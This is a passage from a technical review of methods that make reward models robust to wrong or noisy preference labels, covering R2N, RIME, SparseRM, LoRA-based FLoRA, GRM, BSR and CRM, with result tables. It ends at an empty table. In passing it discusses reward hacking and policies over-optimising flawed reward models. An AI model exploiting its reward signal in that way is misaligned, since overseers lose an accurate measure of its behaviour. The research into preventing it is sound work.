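A simplified calculation shows how wrong labels could interfere with the rule for adding connections. Suppose a single-layer reward model still gives all segments equal scores. The gradient for a missing connection is then half the average difference in that input between preferred and rejected segments. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 and a relevant input averages 0.3 higher in preferred segments, its gradient is about 0.15. In a batch of 128 pairs, the gradients of random inputs have a standard deviation of about 0.044, so there is only about a 10 percent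 chance that any of the 154 random inputs in Cheetah-run has a gradient exceeding 0.15.

If a quarter of the labels are reversed, the relevant input's expected gradient falls to 0.075, and about 14 of the random inputs will have larger gradients by chance, so R2N would add many useless connections. Averaging over 1,000 pairs instead of 128 would reduce the standard deviation of the random gradients to about 0.016, and the relevant input would stand out again. R2N might therefore still work with randomly reversed labels if it averaged over enough pairs.

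R2N would have more difficulty with errors that follow a pattern. If a teacher mistakenly favors robots that move their arms more, arm movement predicts the labels, and R2N will add connections to it. The random features in the main experiments may also have been unusually easy to filter out. When Muslimani and colleagues drew each distracting feature from the distribution of a real one, R2N still beat PEBBLE in Cheetah-run, by 220 to 94, but the two performed comparably in Walker-walk.

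### Label errors that depend on the comparison

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied errors of this kind in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulations, the probability that the teacher reverses a label depends on features of the two segments. For example, the teacher may confuse similar movements, or misjudge segments that differ greatly in the torque applied to the joints. The researchers did not test R2N. They tested RIME, which is designed to handle wrong labels, and PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no mechanism for doing so.

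RIME keeps a label that agrees with the reward model's prediction and reverses one that strongly disagrees with it. This should work well when the model has learned the preference from the correct labels and the errors are random. But when the model gives both segments almost the same score, wrong and correct labels disagree with its prediction about equally. This makes RIME vulnerable to margin-dependent noise, a type of simulated noise that reverses the labels of exactly those pairs. The table gives RIME's average return over five runs of a cheetah task without added features.

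| Where the errors fall | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with equal probability | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Large differences in torque | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| Nearly equal predicted scores | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Similar movements with nearly equal scores | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

RIME failed completely in the cheetah task when 40 percent of the labels were wrong and the errors fell on pairs with nearly equal scores (margin-dependent noise). But in Walker-walk it performed better under margin-dependent noise than under uniform noise at error rates from 10 to 30 percent. Across three tasks and eight types of patterned noise, the average return was below the uniform-noise result in 83 percent of comparisons at a 10 percent error rate, but in only 46 percent at a 20 percent error rate. Many of these differences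 are small relative to the variation between runs.

Li, Kethireddy and Das also conclude that methods without protection against wrong labels can outperform RIME in most settings. The average returns in their tables support this only for the cheetah. With uniform noise excluded, RIME had the highest return of the four methods in 4 of 28 comparisons for the cheetah, 15 of 28 for the walker and 20 of 28 for the quadruped. If the methods were equally good, each would come first in about 7 of 28. SURF often did worst, possibly because it trains on labels from its own reward model and so multiplies that model's mistakes.

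Patterned errors can also do less harm than random ones. In a pole-balancing task, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model served as the teacher. It chose wrongly in 45.8 percent of comparisons, but mostly between images that looked alike, and the policy reached a return of −201. With the same rate of random errors, the return was −2,237. The error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much the labels will harm the policy.

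As a remedy, Li, Kethireddy and Das trained RIME only on the pairs least likely to have wrong labels. In Walker-walk, when the wrong labels were on pairs of similar movements, this worked better than ordinary RIME if they knew the error rate. The method also requires knowing which comparisons the teacher tends to get wrong, and few developers would know that.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) respond to conflicting labels by making the reward model larger. Their method, *PrefMoE*, trains several reward networks and combines their scores with weights that depend on the segment. They argue that a single network has to average incompatible preferences. They report better prediction and more reliable policies than single-network baselines in locomotion and manipulation tasks. If disagreement between annotators is systematic, extra capacity may help a model represent it, whereas R2N would at best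 ignore it.

### From control networks to language models

No published work appears to test R2N's procedure on a language-model reward model, and the method would need substantial changes. R2N can delete random connections without losing anything because it starts with an untrained network. But a language model's initial weights already encode information about language, and randomly deleting 80 percent of the connections in even one layer would probably do serious damage.

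Another difference is that each distracting feature in a control task has its own input, so R2N can ignore the feature by cutting that input's connections. A language model has no separate input for length or flattery. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats such features as hidden variables that help to generate the text and that a reward model has to infer from the words.

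Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for units inside trained reward models that track features such as length, bold text and exclamation marks. They found most of them in the early layers and replaced their activations with typical values, changing less than 2 percent of the model's units. The effect on accuracy was small. When the preferred response was the shorter one, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 77.93 to 78.02 percent, still far below its 95.25 percent when the preferred response was longer. Length evidently also affects the score in ways that these units don't account for.

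A more basic obstacle is that distracting features in text often predict the labels. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), a standard reward model's scores correlated with response length at 0.488. R2N's random features had no relation to the teacher's preferences, so their connections tended to stay weak. A connection that carries information about length would have a consistently large gradient, so R2N would keep it. More data may not help either. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that in control tasks with misleading features of this kind, standard reward models soon stopped improving with more preference pairs, which it attributes to a growing reliance on those features.

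The closest attempt with language models seems to be *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025). It treats the language model as a fixed source of $d$ features and assumes that only $k$ of them affect the preference. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the labels are random choices with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the theory covers a simple form of label noise that the R2N experiments left out. With $n$ comparisons, the best achievable squared error in the predicted reward gaps falls from the order of

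$$\frac{d}{n} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}.$$

For 2,000 features of which 50 matter, that is a reduction from $2{,}000/n$ to about $184/n$, ignoring constants. A sparse model would then need roughly a tenth as many comparisons for the same error. Finding the best 50 features exactly would take too long, but Yao and colleagues prove that L1 regularization comes close under certain conditions on the data. They also report that it improved accuracy on language-model preference data. (*SparseRM* (2025) also trains a small scoring head, on sparse features from inside a language model.)

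Unlike R2N, this method never adds a connection back after a fixed interval, and it leaves the language model unchanged. If developers trained the language model too, it could pass memorized labels through a single feature, as it could through InfoRM's bottleneck.

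## SparseRM and FLoRA: training few parameters

If developers freeze the language model, it can't memorize wrong labels. The features used to compute the score come entirely from earlier training, and only a small number of other weights learn from the preference data.

The number of trained parameters then controls complexity. To protect privacy, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) trains only a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers in the final hidden state of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, plus a constant, for a total of 2,049 parameters.

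Even a head this small can memorize a small dataset. A weighted sum of $d$ numbers can match any labels on up to $d$ pairs, as long as no pair's difference in hidden states is a linear combination of the others'. The head could therefore fit 2,000 random labels perfectly, but on 100,000 pairs it would have to rely on patterns that many pairs share. Whether the trained part counts as small depends on the number of labels as well as the size of the language model.

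### Sparse autoencoders and the SparseRM head

*SparseRM*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, freezes a language model and trains a small head on selected features from one of its intermediate layers. The main experiments use Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, whose hidden state contains 3,584 numbers. Individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person would recognize, so the method first uses a sparse autoencoder to translate the hidden state into features.

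A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state $z$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat z = W_d f + b_d.$$

The encoder produces a long list of feature activations $f$, with ReLU setting the negative ones to zero. The decoder uses $f$ to compute $\hat z$, an approximation of $z$. Training minimizes $\|z-\hat z\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$, where the first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes the sum of the activations, which drives most of them to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the dictionary direction for one feature. Training the autoencoder requires no preference labels, and SparseRM uses autoencoders that other researchers had already published.

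SparseRM next selects features related to the preference. It counts how often each feature is active at the end of preferred responses and at the end of rejected ones, and keeps the $K$ features with the largest difference in each direction, with $K = 128$. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that people often answer wrongly, the chosen features included one for untrue remarks and one for joking and pranks.

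SparseRM computes the inner product of the hidden state with each of the 256 chosen directions and feeds the results to the head. The activations would be a poorer input because most of them are zero in any one response, while the inner products are nearly always nonzero. The head uses a layer of 512 units to turn the 256 numbers into a score. It has $256 \times 512 + 512 + 512 + 1 = 132{,}097$ trained parameters, consistent with the 0.13 million the paper reports.

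The head trains on a margin loss, $\max(0, \gamma - (s^+ - s^-))$, where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and $\gamma$ is a fixed margin. Once the preferred response leads by $\gamma$, the pair stops affecting training, so the gaps don't keep growing as they do under the Bradley–Terry loss. Accuracy was 0.4 to 2.2 points higher than with Bradley–Terry. The drawback is that the gap no longer measures how divided annotators are, because the expected loss is lowest at a gap of $\gamma$ whether 55 or 95 percent of them prefer the response.

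### How much the sparse features contribute

The researchers trained SparseRM on about 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets: TruthfulQA, the safety dataset SafeRLHF, and a set of red-teaming prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful answers. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, SparseRM was the most accurate reward model on TruthfulQA and beat most of the four alternatives on the other two datasets. It trained less than 1 percent as many parameters as the alternatives, which trained between 39 million and 108 million. However, none of the alternatives trained the whole language model, and 1,000 pairs is very little data for a reward model. A method that trains more parameters might catch up if given more data.

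The researchers also varied the input to the head. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each version agreed with the label.

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Projections onto chosen directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

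Most of the accuracy evidently comes from the frozen language model. Random directions did only 1.4 to 2.9 points worse than the chosen ones, and the whole hidden state, without an autoencoder, did at least as well.

This makes the sweep over $K$ weaker evidence for controlling complexity than it first appears. The researchers tried values from 8 to 512, which correspond to heads with about 9,000 to 525,000 parameters. Accuracy was lower below 128, and beyond 128 the gains shrank or reversed. The researchers suggest that the extra features were noisy or irrelevant. But the whole hidden state contains all the information in any set of projections, including the irrelevant parts. If irrelevant inputs hurt the head at $K = 512$, they should also have hurt the head on the whole hidden state. The reversal may be specific to the added directions, or small enough to be chance.

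The head is also large compared with its training data, with 132 parameters for each of the 1,000 pairs. That is more than enough to memorize every label, right or wrong, if training ran for long enough. SparseRM restricts the information available to the head rather than its size.

To test the reward models as data filters, the researchers had a policy write one correct and one deliberately incorrect answer to each question. They discarded pairs in which the reward model scored the incorrect answer higher, then trained the policy on the rest with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from preference pairs. On SafeRLHF, the 9-billion-parameter policy reached 78.1 percent accuracy without filtering, 78.7 percent with filtering by the head on the whole hidden state, and 79.9 percent with filtering by SparseRM. The researchers attribute the last difference to sparse features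 remaining more reliable on text that the policy itself writes. But that difference is 1.2 points, and each accuracy, if measured on 1,000 test pairs, has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The experiment also can't reveal overoptimization, because DPO doesn't train the policy to maximize the reward model's score.

### SparseRM and wrong labels

The SparseRM experiments did not include reversed labels, and the original data contained little noise for the model to resist. A model is unlikely to match 94 percent of held-out labels if many more than 6 percent of them are random errors. By comparison, standard reward models matched only 70 to 75 percent of the labels in Anthropic's data.

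Feature selection would probably still work with random label errors. If a feature is active in 15 percent of the better responses and 5 percent of the worse ones, reversing a quarter of the labels would shrink the difference from 10 points to 5. Over 1,000 pairs, the difference for an equally common feature unrelated to the preference would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the useful feature would still stand out from most of the others. The head is more vulnerable because it can fit individual errors.

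Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did test reversed labels in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, though on yes-or-no classification instead of preferences. They used 113 datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a headline had made the front page. They froze the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, reversed between 0 and 50 percent of the training labels, and compared a simple classifier trained on the whole hidden state with one trained on 128 sparse features. On average, the sparse features gave no meaningful improvement at any noise level.

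They also often did worse on unfamiliar text, for example when the researchers changed the language of the test examples. That conflicts with SparseRM's explanation for its better policies. But Kantamneni and colleagues used the activations directly, an approach that also did worse in SparseRM, and projections might have done better. Both of their classifiers used a frozen language model, so the experiment doesn't show whether freezing the model protects against wrong labels.

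### SARM: a sparse layer over a trainable network

Adding a sparse layer does not necessarily reduce complexity much. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built SARM to make reward scores easier to explain. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, removed the later layers, and made the reward a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. They froze the encoder but trained all the language-model layers below it, with three passes over 80,000 preference pairs.

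The resulting weights are fairly easy to interpret. For instance, a feature that responds to unethical or dangerous advice has a negative weight. Changing the weight of a safety-related feature raised the scores of safe answers to safety prompts and barely affected other scores.

The size of the sparse layer made little difference when the language model's weights could change during training. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SARM's score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, stayed between 62.0 and 62.9 as the number of active features rose from 48 to 240. Quadrupling the dictionary size also had little effect. Keeping only the first 7 layers of the language model instead of the first 14 lowered the score much more, from 62.5 to 36.2.

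The pretrained features did help. In a larger version of SARM, replacing the autoencoder's encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4. Both versions had the same number of parameters, so lower capacity can't explain the drop.

### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is less strict than freezing the whole language model. It lets a layer change, but only in a limited number of ways. Suppose that $W$ is a matrix of weights with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Ordinary training can alter all $dk$ of them. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

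$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ scales the update. The number $r$, called the rank, is usually small. $A$ compresses the layer's input into $r$ numbers and $B$ spreads them over its outputs, so the update acts like a bottleneck of width $r$ alongside the frozen layer. $B$ starts at zero, which means that training begins from the original network.

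A $256 \times 256$ matrix has 65,536 weights. At rank 16, the two thin matrices together have $16 \times (256+256) = 8{,}192$, an eighth as many. At a fixed rank, this fraction shrinks as the matrix grows. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, a typical size in a 7-billion-parameter language model, rank 16 means training about 131,000 weights, or 0.8 percent of the full 16.8 million.

*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) offers a theory of how low-rank updates could limit how much a model fits wrong labels. The rank restricts how many arbitrary labels the update can memorize, so with enough training data it has to learn general patterns. The paper also argues that gradient descent learns the clean patterns in early passes and memorizes wrong labels later, at a point that depends on the rank and the noise rate. It uses this to look for wrong labels by comparing the predictions of a high-rank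 and a low-rank update.

### FLoRA: teaching a robot a new style

*FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) applied low-rank updates to the reward models of robots that could already perform a task. In one simulation, a robot arm can close a drawer, and a user would like it to do so from the right. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole reward model on 200 comparisons expressing this preference, it gave high rewards only in a narrow region of the arm's possible positions. A policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side but might push the table instead of the drawer. The researchers call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

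FLoRA freezes the original reward model, which has three hidden layers of 256 units, and trains a rank-16 update for each hidden layer. A simulated teacher compares segments of the robot's behavior by the sum of their original and style rewards. The next table shows average returns over five runs, using the larger of the two label counts for each task. Higher returns are better, including when they are negative.

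| Task | New labels | Original task, fine-tuning | Original task, FLoRA | Style, fine-tuning | Style, FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer-Close | 400 | 3,412 | 4,622 | −10.7 | −3.9 |
| Button-Press | 400 | 1,290 | 1,825 | −7.4 | −4.4 |
| Button-Press-Wall | 400 | 727 | 1,645 | −4.9 | −13.4 |
| Walker | 100 | 333 | 686 | 864 | 917 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 319 | 450 | −45 | −41 |
| Quadruped | 100 | 118 | 191 | 844 | 870 |

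With the smaller label counts included (between 20 and 200), FLoRA did better than fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons on the original task and in 8 on the new style. It had a higher return on the original task than SURF, which adds labels from the reward model itself, in 8 of the 12. Adding FLoRA to SURF raised that return in every comparison, so the two methods seem to help in different ways.

The researchers also used 100 comparisons to train a four-legged robot to follow a person from a particular side. The robot reached its goal in 65 percent of 20 trials with FLoRA, 75 percent with SURF and 10 percent with fine-tuning. But it came close to hitting the person in 40 percent of trials with SURF, compared with 10 percent with FLoRA.

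FLoRA needs few new labels partly because it starts from a reward model already trained on many. The original models learned from 500 comparisons in the walking and running tasks, 5,000 in Drawer-Close and 20,000 in the button tasks. A developer training a reward model from an ordinary language model has no earlier reward function to preserve.

Marta and colleagues tried ranks of 2, 8, 16 and 32 in the cheetah task and found that the rank had fairly little effect on adaptation to the new style, even though the update to a $256 \times 256$ matrix grew from 1,024 to 16,384 weights. This doesn't contradict the theory of label noise, because the task used at most a few dozen labels and even the smallest update had enough weights to memorize them all. The scale of the update, $\alpha$, mattered more. A larger $\alpha$ improved the style but worsened performance on the original task. FLoRA may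 therefore help mainly by keeping the new reward close to the old one, and less by training few parameters.

The simulated teacher that labeled FLoRA's training comparisons erred in about 10 percent of them. The researchers did not vary this rate or repeat the experiments with a perfect teacher, so the results don't show how much wrong labels affect FLoRA. Fine-tuning might well have failed on the drawer task even with perfect labels, because 200 comparisons about left and right contain little information about how to close a drawer.

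### Preferences that the frozen features miss

If a frozen language model represents two responses almost identically, no head can reliably tell them apart. Suppose two programs have nearly the same hidden states, but one contains a subtle bug. The head could separate them only with very large weights, which would also magnify irrelevant differences between other responses. Freezing the representation holds constant what Dong and colleagues call the embedding loss, so more preference data cannot reduce it.

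Methods like these freeze the language model in the hope that it has already learned the useful features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), which keeps updating the reward head during policy training, argues that the language model has learned general features from a very large amount of text, while the head has only preference data to learn from. The paper also cites earlier work in which retraining just the last layer made networks more robust, and adds that retraining the full reward model would take too much computation.

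A reward model with few trained parameters can underfit. *OR Else* (2026) froze a compressed 1-billion-parameter Llama model and trained a head with about a million parameters on 8,000 preference pairs. After three passes, the reward model agreed with only 60 to 61 percent of the labels it had trained on, so it had not overfitted but had learned little about the preference. A head of that size could in principle have memorized far more of the labels, so limited training must be part of the explanation.

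Frozen features may work better for some preferences than for others. SparseRM's good results are on truthfulness and safety. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) combined frozen layers with a variant of LoRA in reward models of 400 million parameters. These models rivaled ones more than 175 times larger on reasoning and safety, but still had difficulty with conversational preferences. Perhaps language models learn from ordinary text to recognize whether a statement is false or dangerous, but represent less clearly what makes one helpful answer better than another.

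*Reusing Embeddings* (2025) found a similar split, and is the most relevant of these experiments to label noise because it varied the quality of annotation. It compared heads with fewer than 600,000 parameters, trained on frozen features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with reward models in which the language model itself was trainable. When annotation quality was low, the small heads did as well or better. They also performed comparably on Anthropic's harmlessness data, but did worse on the helpfulness data because the trainable models gained more from better and more plentiful annotations.

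This result is roughly what we would expect if freezing keeps a reward model from fitting errors but also from learning finer distinctions. But lower capacity may not fully explain the advantage with poor labels. The paper also reports that the small heads are much less sensitive to training settings, so some of the larger models may have been harder to tune.

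## Full-size reward models with penalties or cleaner labels

Freezing the language model limits what a reward model can learn from good labels as well as bad ones. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a small head on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The resulting reward model agreed with 63.9 percent of held-out labels after training on 40,000 preference pairs and 63.8 percent after training on 400,000. When they trained the language model too, the same increase in data raised accuracy from 68.8 to 72.1 percent.

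Developers can instead keep the full-size network trainable and either add a penalty to its loss or reduce the influence of wrong labels. A penalty lowers the model's effective complexity without changing its capacity. Cleaning the labels leaves fewer errors for the model to fit and doesn't restrict the model itself.

### A penalty that preserves pretrained features

Yang and colleagues designed their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) to prevent damage early in training. The language model starts with useful features, but the scalar head starts with random weights. For a linear head with weights $w$, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the preferred response's hidden state $h^+$ is

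$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^+} = -\sigma(-\Delta r)\,w,$$

where $\Delta r$ is the score gap. The rejected response has the same gradient with the opposite sign. Training therefore moves the two hidden states apart along $w$, even while $w$ is still an arbitrary direction. Earlier research on other networks had found that a random head can distort pretrained features in this way and make the network less accurate on unfamiliar data. Yang and colleagues confirmed the effect in preference learning.

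GRM keeps the original layer that predicts the next token and adds the reward head beside it. Both use the same hidden states, and training minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

so the hidden states have to remain useful for writing text. The researchers tried three versions of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$. The simplest, which became their default, is

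$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(b\,\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi(y^+ \mid x)$ is the probability that the model would write the preferred response and $b$ is a constant. A whole response often has a log-probability hundreds of nats below zero. Unless $b$ is tiny, the loss is then almost exactly $-b\log\pi(y^+ \mid x)$, the ordinary loss for learning to write that response, multiplied by $b$. The other two versions use DPO, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. One of them also compares both probabilities with those of the original language model.

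Yang and colleagues derive these losses from a worst-case argument. They look for a reward model that fits the preference pairs and that an adversarial policy, subject to a KL penalty, gains as little as possible from exploiting. Under certain assumptions, this problem reduces to the reward loss plus two text-generation terms. In the derivation, the reward completely determines the policy, but GRM's two heads share only their hidden states, so the argument motivates GRM without guaranteeing that it limits exploitation.

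The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of reward models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The prompts and responses in HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are of different kinds from those in the training data.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Label smoothing | 40,000 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
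| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| Standard | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Label smoothing | 400,000 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

On all three tests, GRM's lead over the standard model was larger with less data. On the two unfamiliar datasets, GRM did better with 40,000 pairs than the standard model did with 400,000. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, a version of GRM with a linear head led the standard model on the original version of RewardBench by 10.1 points with 40,000 pairs and by 3.2 points with 400,000. A useful penalty should help more when preference data are scarce, because that is when the language model's existing features matter most.

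To test resistance to wrong labels, the researchers trained reward models on 20,000 pairs that a gold model had labeled, with 25 percent of the labels reversed. Most of the reward models other than GRM led to more severe overoptimization than they had with accurate labels. With GRM, the gold score rose from 0 to a peak above 1.0 and dropped little afterward, both in best-of-$n$ sampling and in reinforcement learning. GRM also had an advantage over other models when the labels were accurate, so its benefit is not specific to noisy labels.

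It may be stable because the default text-generation loss depends only weakly on whether the labels are right. If a label is reversed, the model learns to write the worse response, but this still uses most of the same language features. DPO relies on the comparison between the two responses, which might also explain why the DPO versions were less accurate with 40,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that random reversals may not resemble human errors, and they tested no model above 10 billion parameters.

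### A penalty on the average score

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute poor generalization to the length of the hidden-state vectors. With a linear head, a response's score is

$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the head's weights $w$ and the hidden state $h$. The length of $w$ starts near 1 and hardly changes during training. To widen the score gaps, training therefore mainly has to move the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses farther apart or turn the difference between them toward $w$. Hong and colleagues found that the distance between the two did grow, and that it varied more and more from pair to pair, with a long tail of very large values. They hypothesize that excessive variation in $\|h\|$ is a major cause of the problem, by analogy with classifiers that become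 overconfident.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), adds the square of the average score in each batch to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BSR}} = \left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) + r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]\right)^2,$$

where $B$ is the number of pairs in the batch. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty.

This penalty does not directly limit the gap between two scores, which is all the Bradley–Terry loss depends on. If every pair in a batch had scores of 6 and 4, the penalty would be 25. If every pair had scores of 1 and −1, the gap would be the same but the penalty would be zero. The penalty would also be zero for scores of 10 and −10, so a reward model could memorize a wrong label with a gap of 20 points without being penalized. Any protection against wrong labels would have to be indirect. Hong and colleagues found that BSR made the lengths of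 the hidden states more uniform, on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

The researchers trained reward models on 51,200 pairs of responses from 17 language models, then tested them on new prompts, on responses from four other language models, and on new prompts with responses from those four models. BSR was more accurate than the baselines in every setting. A gold model supplied the labels, so these tests measured generalization, not resistance to annotators' mistakes. The researchers use "over-optimization" to mean accuracy that rises on familiar data but stalls or falls elsewhere, which is closer to what is usually called overfitting.

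They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Skywork-Reward, a curated set of 80,000 pairs. BSR improved accuracy by more than 5 percent on RM-Bench, a benchmark with difficult comparisons. A policy trained against the BSR model produced responses that were 40 percent shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 7 percent. The shorter, better responses suggest that BSR reduced the influence of length on the reward.

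### Two models that select pairs for each other

Cleaning the data requires a way to find wrong labels. A reward model that has learned the shared preference will have a high loss on most pairs that contradict it, so developers could discard the pairs with the highest loss. But if the model has also learned some of the errors, this method will keep the labels that agree with them, and further training will make the model more confident in its mistakes.

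Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, first measured how much wrong labels could harm a policy. They trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on unaltered labels and another with 30 percent of the labels reversed, then trained a policy against each. The policy trained against the clean reward model won 74.3 percent of comparisons, and the other won 48.7 percent. These figures add up to more than 100, so both policies were presumably compared with a common opponent. The noisy model's policy also moved farther from its starting point, and its gold score declined late in training.

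This might have barely shown up in held-out accuracy. In a separate experiment on Anthropic's data, reversing 20 percent of the training labels lowered a standard reward model's held-out accuracy only from 68.05 to 66.47 percent.

Their method, Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), trains two reward models at once:

1. Before each pass over the data, sort the pairs by how strongly one of the models agrees with the label, with the largest score gaps first.
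2. For each batch, have each model compute its loss on every pair and select the pairs with the lowest loss.
3. Train each model on the pairs that the other one selected.

The researchers kept 80 percent of each batch when they had reversed 0 or 20 percent of the labels, and 70 percent when they had reversed 40 percent. After training, they selected the model that did better on held-out data. The next table shows the RewardBench accuracy of models trained on Anthropic's data.

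| Training method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| One model selects its own pairs | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| Sorting, with no pairs removed | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
| Two models select pairs, without sorting | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| CRM | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

Using two models helped, since a single model that selected its own pairs did worse than CRM at every noise level. But sorting the pairs without removing any accounted for about 70 percent of CRM's gain when 40 percent of the labels were reversed. CRM's lead over standard training also shrank slightly as noise increased, from 11.1 points to 9.9. If removing wrong labels were the main benefit, the lead should have grown. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CRM also removes errors in the original data, which might explain part of its large gain when no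 noise was added.

Sorting and filtering may work against each other. The loss is lowest where the model agrees most strongly with the label, so sorting gathers wrong labels in the last batches. CRM then removes the same share of every batch, so it discards many correct labels early in the pass and keeps many wrong ones at the end. If the sorting were perfect, filtering would not change the overall proportion of wrong labels.

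The researchers also checked how well high loss identifies wrong labels. After training with 40 percent of the labels reversed, they examined the 40 percent of pairs with the highest loss. With CRM, 83 percent of these pairs had reversed labels, compared with 78 percent with standard training. The standard model was evidently large enough to store many exceptions, but it had not memorized most of the wrong labels.

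CRM also worked well without smaller networks. With no reversed labels, two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models scored 77.22 percent on RewardBench, compared with 72.96 percent for a single 7-billion-parameter model that took slightly less computation to train. Two 7-billion-parameter models scored 86.17 percent.

### Leaving suspect labels unmatched

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe SelectiveRM, which looks for labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions for similar responses. It matches training labels to predictions using optimal transport, the problem of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. SelectiveRM uses ratings of single responses rather than preference pairs, and converts each rating to 1 if it is above the average and 0 otherwise.

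The cost of matching the label of response $i$ to the prediction for response $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(y_i, \hat r_j),$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are embeddings of the two responses (with their prompts) from a frozen language model, $y_i$ is the label, $\hat r_j$ is the prediction, and $\ell$ is the loss. A match is cheap only if the responses are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.

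Ordinary optimal transport would have to match every label, including the wrong ones, but SelectiveRM matches only a fraction $\kappa$ of the labels. With $N$ responses, it chooses nonnegative amounts $T_{ij}$ that minimize $\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}C_{ij}$, where the amounts for each label and each prediction add up to at most $1/N$ and all the amounts add up to $\kappa$. The reward model then takes a gradient step on $\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\ell(y_i,\hat r_j)$, which unmatched labels do not affect, and the procedure repeats.

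For example, suppose four responses have nearly identical embeddings and the model predicts 0.8 for each. Three have the label 1 and one has the label 0. With squared-error loss, matching a label of 1 adds about 0.04 to the total, and matching the label of 0 adds about 0.64. If $\kappa = 0.75$, the plan with the lowest total matches the three 1s and leaves out the 0. That is right if the 0 is a mistake, but wrong if the fourth response contains a subtle error that the embedding doesn't capture.

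Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on three datasets after adding wrong labels to the training data. They froze the language model and trained only a three-layer head, so SelectiveRM combines a restricted model with cleaner data. The head still had roughly a million weights, enough to memorize many labels, and they also used early stopping. They compared SelectiveRM with 16 other training methods, including standard training, that used the same kind of head. The table gives $R^2$ on unaltered test labels for SelectiveRM and five of the other methods. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

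| Method | Response to wrong labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
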